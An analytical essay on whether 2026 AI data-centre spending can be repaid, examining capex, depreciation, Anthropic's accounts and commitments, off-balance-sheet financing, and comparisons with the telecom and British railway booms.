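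Token use also has to produce revenue. Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that Google Cloud's revenue slightly more than doubled, to $30.7 billion, in the third quarter. That revenue grew less than half as fast as the token count, though the comparison is rough because Google Cloud sells many other things.

Finally, Google gains if investors believe in the demand, because it is asking them to accept about $200 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. Google is also spending its own money on that belief, but this is only mildly reassuring, since UUNET also built at nearly the rate it advertised.

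### The revenue needed to repay a year's investment

Suppose a company invests *I* in equipment that lasts *n* years and wants a yearly return of *r*. If it keeps a share *m* of each dollar of revenue after running costs such as electricity and staff, it needs yearly revenue of

R = (I / m) × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

for *n* years. The fraction on the right is the same one a bank uses to set equal payments on a loan.

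This calculation starts from $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' spending guidance for 2026. Google says about 65% of its technical investment goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% on data centres, parts of which last seven to 40 years. The calculation assumes that all four companies spend in these proportions, that the data centres last 20 years on average, that investors want a return of 10% a year, and that 60% of revenue is left after running costs.

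The servers cost $474 billion and require payments of $109 billion a year. The buildings cost $256 billion and require $30 billion a year. Dividing the total annual payments of $139 billion by 0.6 gives $232 billion of revenue a year. The table gives results under different assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| None | $232 billion |
| Servers last eight years | $198 billion |
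| Servers last four years | $300 billion |
| Investors accept 5% | $190 billion |
| Investors want 15% | $277 billion |
| 40% of revenue is left after running costs | $347 billion |
| Servers last four years, investors want 15%, and 40% is left | $518 billion |

This revenue must come on top of what the companies would have earned anyway, and it pays for only one year's investment. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. On the original assumptions, they would then need about $550 billion of extra revenue a year to pay for both years' investment. Not all of that revenue has to come from AI, because some of the spending is on other things. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion of spending in the third quarter.

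AI companies pay much of their revenue to cloud companies, so adding the two groups' revenue together would count some money twice. Looking at Google alone gives a cleaner comparison. Google's share of the $232 billion is $63 billion a year, for about $200 billion of investment. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue has risen by at least $15 billion in a year, or $61 billion at an annual rate. That increase is about enough to pay for one year's investment at the 2026 level.

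However, much of that revenue came from equipment from earlier years, and it must also cover the cost of that equipment. Google's customers also include Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Google can count on that money only if Anthropic keeps increasing its revenue or raising money from investors.

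### How long the chips last

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected life, and the share they record each year is called depreciation. If 65% of Google's $51.4 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter went on equipment lasting six years, that equipment would add $5.6 billion a year to its costs. A three-year life would raise that to $11.1 billion, reducing Google's reported profits in those three years even though it had spent the same amount of cash.

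This is ordinary accounting, unlike WorldCom's treatment of its leases, but it means that profits reflect a surge in spending only gradually. Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after capital expenditure, reflects it immediately. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026.

A server can stop being worth running long before it breaks, because if new chips do the same job with much less electricity, the rent on old ones may fall below the cost of powering them. So far, rising rents on older chips suggest that six years is a reasonable estimate of their useful life. Cramer also reported that, from 2027, CoreWeave would earn more a year on chips it bought four years ago than in any year since it bought them. But those rents reflect a shortage. If the price of new chips falls as SemiAnalysis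 expects, customers will have less reason to pay so much for old ones, and the companies that bought chips at the highest prices will be hurt most.

### Anthropic's revenue and commitments

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public, so its finances are unusually easy to check. The first-quarter figures in the table are the half-year totals that Rijo reports minus the second-quarter figures.

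| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Increase in revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | | | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than 12 times that of a year earlier, but growth slowed from the second quarter in dollars as well as in percentage terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes about $600 million of the slowdown in dollar growth to price cuts and discounts. Without them, revenue would have risen by about $6.0 billion, still less than in the second quarter.

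The operating loss is less worrying than it looks. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute rented at short notice, which cost much more than compute under long contracts, and $2.0 billion spent on matching employees' donations. Without the matching donations, the company would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, but the payments stretch to 2045. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic may be able to avoid $213.8 billion of the total, because it can end some agreements and others depend on conditions that haven't been met.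 But it expects to pay another $150 to $175 billion under agreements that don't fix an amount.

The payments for the next 12 months are slightly more than $67.8 billion, which is a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could cover a shortfall for a while, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company also planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 to $63 billion before fees.

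After that, Anthropic's revenue needs to grow. The commitments average $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To keep them to 60% of revenue, Anthropic needs revenue of about $194 billion a year, or 2.9 times its third-quarter rate. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would get there in a little over eight months. At 10% a quarter, which is still 46% a year, it would take almost three years, and Anthropic would have to find other money for the payments due in the meantime.

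### Debt, guarantees and supplier investment

Until recently the largest technology companies paid for most of their data centres out of their own cash, but now they and their partners are borrowing heavily. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the Federal Reserve's first detailed account of this borrowing, published in November. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Outstanding public debt of this kind exceeded $1.1 trillion. That figure excludes private loans, for which nobody has a good total.

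Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) also have more than $3 trillion of obligations that do not count as debt. Over $1 trillion of this is rent on leases that have not started. The other $2 trillion or more is guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Alphabet reported about $1.08 trillion of future purchases, leases and similar obligations at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald's figures.

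The $3 trillion is the most the companies could have to pay over many years, not a forecast of losses, and they will get computing power in return for much of it. The Federal Reserve warned that the figure is not directly comparable with debt. For example, a payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today if money earns 5% a year.

Meta's data centres in Louisiana and Texas show how such arrangements work. Meta is providing $8.2 billion, or 20% of the expected $41 billion cost, and other investors are providing the remaining $32.8 billion. Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Developers can borrow cheaply against a lease to a company as creditworthy as Meta, and the construction debt stays off Meta's accounts.

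Chip makers take on risk differently. They often guarantee the future value of the chips that secure a customer's loan (樊, 2026, *美联储重磅报告*). Suppose a customer borrows $100 million to buy chips, and the maker guarantees that they will still be worth $40 million after three years. If the customer fails and the chips sell for $10 million, the maker owes the lender $30 million. The maker would probably owe this money just as its sales were falling, because weak demand would cause both. The telecom equipment makers that lent to their customers ran much the same risk.

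Suppliers also buy shares in their customers. Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave, which buys its chips, earlier in 2026, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026). The Federal Reserve calls such arrangements "circular financing". The sales are real, but part of the demand depends on the seller's own money. That part is small for CoreWeave, since $2 billion is about 15% of one year's revenue and the company borrows far more elsewhere. Published industry totals mix chip makers' guarantees with ordinary purchase contracts, so how much demand suppliers are supporting across the industry is unknown.

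Losses could spread well beyond the technology companies. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies and funds involved, including utilities. That exposure includes loans to very strong borrowers, so most of it is probably safe. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskier debt. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that selloffs can get worse when investors can't tell who holds the risk.

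### Will demand keep up?

Evidence beyond sellers' claims supports the case that demand exceeds supply. Anthropic, which has no reason to overpay, spent $5.0 billion in one quarter on compute at well above the long-term price. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance by $5 billion and blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late. Amazon believes its cloud revenue can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would nearly double it in two years.

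Rising revenue has also changed some sceptics' minds. The journalist Derek Thompson had been very certain that AI was a bubble, because he thought spending was rising faster than revenue could. By March 2026 he was much less sure, after new agents doubled Anthropic's revenue in two months.

Paul Kedrosky, an investor whom Thompson interviewed that month, had not changed his view. He argued that builders of railways and fibre networks had also been right about the importance of what they were building, but had still built so much that they could not repay their debts. He also thought the revenue from agents might be a "sugar high", because software engineers are unusually keen to use AI and growth could slow after most of them have adopted it, before other professions catch up.

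Anthropic's quarterly revenue has risen 3.6-fold since the first quarter, so growth did not fade as soon as that interview might have led readers to expect. But the third-quarter slowdown fits Kedrosky's argument, and so does Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Their spending can't keep growing that fast, because at that rate a customer that spends $10 million this year would be spending $7.3 billion in three years. Anthropic will need many more large customers, and it had only about 250 that spent over $10 million a year.

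Both sides could be right, because they are mostly talking about different years. CoreWeave says it is "largely sold out through 2027", while SemiAnalysis made its deepest cuts for 2029 and 2030. A server installed in 2027 has to earn money until about 2033, so today's shortage is good evidence of demand for only the first part of its life. The telecom capacity shortage of 1997 was partly real too, and a glut followed within a few years.

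The longest contracts depend on even more distant forecasts. About half of Anthropic's commitments fall between 2031 and 2045, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts more than ten years ahead rarely get the timing right.

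## Is the telecom boom a fair comparison for AI?

In *Technology Bubbles*, the economist Paul Krugman (2025) draws lessons about AI from the telecom boom and Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. He argues that enthusiasts can be right about a technology's potential even when the companies that develop it lose money. In *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?*, Martin Alderson accepts that AI investors may face a painful correction but thinks telecom is "the wrong mental model".

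Set out in steps, the argument from telecom to AI runs as follows.

1. Companies are investing in AI because they forecast rapid growth.
2. Their forecast relies on weak measurements, or on figures from people who gain if others believe them.
3. Companies will build more capacity than paying customers need.
4. AI resembles telecom in these respects.
5. So AI investment will disappoint investors.

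The third premise matters most. If it is true, investors should expect trouble whether or not AI resembles telecom. But it is a prediction, so the comparison is useful only if it helps us judge how likely that prediction is.

### Forecasts, measurements and paying customers

One objection to the first premise is that companies are responding to a shortage they can already see. Customers are bidding up the rent on chips, and one large cloud company told Alderson that it could not always meet demand at peak times. But a data centre takes two to three years to build, so its owner must still guess what customers will want by then. Alderson finds two scenarios plausible for the next three years. If AI agents spread gradually, a company will need three to four times its present capacity, and if they become mainstream, it will need 30 to 50 times as much.

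He adds that companies facing this choice will sensibly build too much, because running short could lose them the whole market. Suppose each missing unit of capacity costs a company three times as much as an idle one. The company does best if it builds enough to meet demand in 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of possible outcomes. Even if it judges the odds perfectly, it will have idle capacity three times out of four. Alderson thinks the comparison with telecom makes sense here, and this is a good reason to take the third premise seriously.

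The second premise is only partly true of AI. Nobody outside UUNET could check its traffic, whereas outsiders test AI models and Anthropic has published its accounts. But the figures most relevant to future demand, such as token counts and order backlogs, still come from sellers. Critics of the comparison also use poor numbers. Alderson writes that overestimating growth fourfold each year for three years produces a 256-fold error, but the correct figure is 64. He also calls the growth of Internet traffic "linear", although yearly doubling is exponential. Both errors exaggerate the difference between telecom and AI.

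Estimates of whether AI revenue can cover the cost of data centres seem to conflict. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that building $500 billion of data centres a year would require $2 trillion of annual revenue, and that the industry would probably fall $800 billion short. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure is already 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service.

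Both estimates could be right, because Bain's was for data centres that companies had not yet built. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue must grow 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. Revenue would have to grow 2.7-fold over that time, which implies that yearly costs will reach about 3.8 times their present level (1.43 × 2.7). Google's cloud business has recently grown faster than 64%, but Amazon has said only that its own can grow by more than 40%. The third premise is therefore false for 2026, and it is not yet clear whether it will be true for 2028.

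Alderson expects that if companies build for 50-fold growth over three years but get 30-fold growth, customers will use up the excess capacity fairly soon. Thirty-fold growth over three years means demand multiplies by about 3.1 each year, and at that pace it would catch up in less than six months. If growth slowed to 40% a year, catching up would take a year and a half. The longer estimate is safer because slower growth is the most likely cause of an excess.

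### How AI differs from telecom

When Alderson contrasts busy AI chips with dark (unused) fibre, he is comparing AI during its boom with telecom after its crash. Carriers were also short of capacity in 1997, so the shortage of AI capacity in 2026 makes a glut less likely only over the next year or two.

The largest AI investors also have profitable businesses to fall back on, which most new carriers did not. *Are we seeing another dot-com moment?* (Aquije Ballon and Ortiz Chavez) compares the rise in large American companies' share prices since 2023 with the rise from 1997 to 1999. Most of the recent gain came from higher earnings, while the 1990s gain came mainly from investors paying more for each dollar of earnings. But companies now have substantially more debt relative to their equity. Reported earnings also overstate how profitable some of these businesses are. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes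 an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion of paper gains and other non-operating income in the first quarter of 2026, which raised the total earnings of the S&P 500 companies by about 12%.

Existing profits make bankruptcies less likely, but they do little to prevent a glut. They could even make one larger, because a rich company can keep building long after a new carrier would have run out of money.

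Chips also age faster than fibre. Walsh (2026), in *The AI boom's infrastructure problem*, points out that unused cables can stay in the ground until demand catches up, while servers use electricity and quickly lose value. He somewhat overstates how long fibre stays useful, since carriers left much of the old fibre unlit when better fibre became available. Still, a server that lasts six years and sits idle for two loses a third of the time it could earn money. A glut of servers also shrinks as old ones are retired. If a company's servers were spread evenly across all ages and it stopped buying new ones, it would lose a sixth of its original capacity each year. Because chips have short lives, a glut of them ends sooner but costs investors more.

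Alderson's best argument is that new equipment multiplied the capacity of old fibre several hundredfold, whereas the energy efficiency of AI chips improves by only about 40% a year. That makes a glut less likely, but software can also get more work out of the same chips. The economist Servaas Storm reports in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* that the price of a million tokens fell 50-fold, from $20 in late 2022 to $0.40 in August 2025. Cheaper chips and competition presumably explain some of that drop. So far, heavier use has absorbed the savings, since a typical business query grew from under 220 tokens in 2021 to about 22,000 in 2025. If queries stopped growing while software kept improving, companies could end up with far too many data centres. Alderson considers a breakthrough in efficiency the biggest risk to his view.

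Independent tests of AI models make a glut slightly less likely, because investors are less likely to pay for abilities the models lack. But the tests don't measure how much customers will pay for what the models can do.

AI may help improve itself, and telecom had no equivalent. If AI speeds up AI research, better models should attract more customers, and the research itself will use a lot of compute. Both would make a glut less likely. But the same research could also find ways to do each task with much less compute. Suppose AI use triples in a year while the compute needed for each task falls by three-quarters. Total demand for compute then falls by 25% (3 × 0.25 = 0.75), despite rapid technical progress. Demand is therefore harder to forecast, because AI's effect on its own development could push it either way.

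### The railway booms of the 1830s and 1840s

Telecom is only one case, so even a close resemblance to it would not show how such booms usually end. The asset manager Payden & Rygel notes that investors also compare AI with railways and shale oil. Andrew Odlyzko's work on British railways shows how much the lesson depends on which case they choose.

British investors poured money into railways twice within ten years. The first wave, in 1835 and 1836, ended in a fall in share prices, but investors kept paying for construction for about another six years (Odlyzko, 2010, *This time is different*). Most lines cost about twice their original estimates. By January 1840, shareholders had put £18.0 million into a group of newer lines that the market valued at £14.9 million. But established railways were paying dividends of 4.3% on the money invested by early 1843 and 7.3% by July 1847, compared with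 a yield of about 3% on government bonds at the end of 1844. In 1836, John Stuart Mill had thought it absurd that both the Great Western and the London and Southampton railways could pay, but by the end of 1843 both were paying very well.

These investors did well because the revenue forecasts were roughly right. Forecasters counted the people and goods already travelling by road and canal, and assumed that railways would double the number of passengers. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) reports that the combined revenue of six lines in 1843 was 80% of the 1836 forecast, and estimates that it came within 5 to 10% of the forecast by 1845. There were many more passengers than forecasters expected, but they took shorter trips, so the two errors nearly cancelled out.

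In the second wave, investors trusted the same method and lost heavily. Railway revenue was about £6 million in 1845, and investors' plans implied about £60 million by the early 1850s, but revenue in 1852 was £15 million. The plans may have seemed reasonable because revenue had also risen about tenfold in the first wave. Odlyzko suspects that forecasters for different lines counted the same traffic more than once, much as telecom carriers later planned to win the same customers.

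The science writer Dionysius Lardner published figures in October 1846 showing that, for 9,000 miles of railway to earn as much per mile as existing lines, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail transport and passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. These figures should have alarmed investors, but almost nobody in Britain took notice. The economist John Ramsay McCulloch warned investors during both waves of railway investment but was right only about the second, so his general scepticism was much less useful than Lardner's arithmetic.

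Krugman, who used the railway boom of the 1840s as his example, wrote in 2009 that "bubbles always burst sooner or later". Odlyzko offers the railways of the 1830s, whose investors did well, as a counterexample. AI in 2026 has something in common with both booms. Its revenue is real and growing, as railway revenue was in 1843, but companies' plans depend on a few years of extraordinary growth continuing, as railway companies' plans did in 1845.

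The size of a boom is also not enough to tell whether investors will do well. In *Technology manias*, Odlyzko (2008) puts investment at 1.5% of a year's GDP in the American telecom boom and 40% in the railway boom of the 1840s. Both ended badly for investors, while the railway boom of the 1830s, at roughly 14%, was successful.

A large set of past booms is a better starting point than any single boom. Gildea identified about 200 technology booms that required a lot of construction, and three-quarters of them ended in a bust. In those busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Warren and Gildea find that AI shares two features with past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is paying for construction. AI differs in that companies have not yet built ahead of demand from paying customers.

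The number of busts depends on how researchers define a bust. Railway shares fell sharply after 1836, so a rule based only on share prices would count the 1830s as a bust, even though investors who kept their shares did well. Odlyzko criticizes a study by the fund manager Jeremy Grantham on these grounds. Grantham found that prices returned to trend after all 28 manias he examined.

Other railway booms are closer to AI in how companies paid for construction. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes a British boom that added about as much track as the 1840s boom, with the help of opaque accounting and new kinds of finance. In the United States, railways borrowed until they were offering more bonds than investors wanted. Many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed, according to Econofact, an economics website. These cases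 are a reason to watch AI companies' lenders as closely as their customers.

### Share prices and AI progress

If AI investors lose their money, that will not show that forecasts of AI capability were wrong. American internet backbone traffic roughly quadrupled between December 2000 and December 2002, while telecom shares collapsed. Railway revenue eventually passed the £60 million that investors had hoped for in the 1840s, and reached £109 million by 1905, but this came half a century too late for them. American chip shares fell sharply in November 2026, the same month that AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

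Storm combines the two questions. He predicts a crash because he thinks revenue will be too low, debts too high and construction too slow, and because he thinks AI models are reaching a technical limit. He cites the AI critic Gary Marcus, who holds that language models will never reason reliably. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against such a limit, but they don't weaken Storm's points about debt or cheap Chinese competitors. Better models could even intensify that competition if several companies offer them at once.

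People can also be right about share prices for the wrong reason. In 1998 Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the Internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. An investor who believed him and sold telecom shares early in 2000 would have avoided the crash, while one who correctly foresaw the Internet's importance and bought WorldCom would have lost the whole investment.

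Even the financial results look different depending on the dates chosen. *Introduction for Bubbles and Crashes*, from a book by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, describes an index of 400 dot-com shares that rose tenfold from the end of 1997 to March 2000, then lost 80% in nine months, which still left it at twice its starting level. TheMoneyIllusion's *Was the dotcom mania “mad”?* estimates that someone who bought the whole NASDAQ index during 1999 or 2000 could have doubled their money in 18 years, a return of about 3.9% a year. Investors who had put everything into one bankrupt carrier had no such recovery.

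A crash could still slow AI progress, because companies need money to train new models. Fibre kept carrying traffic after its owners failed, and existing models could stay in use too. Their successors would be harder to pay for, although compute would become cheaper for anyone who still had cash. A forecaster would therefore have to estimate how much less compute companies were using for research and training, which could be very different from the fall in their share prices.
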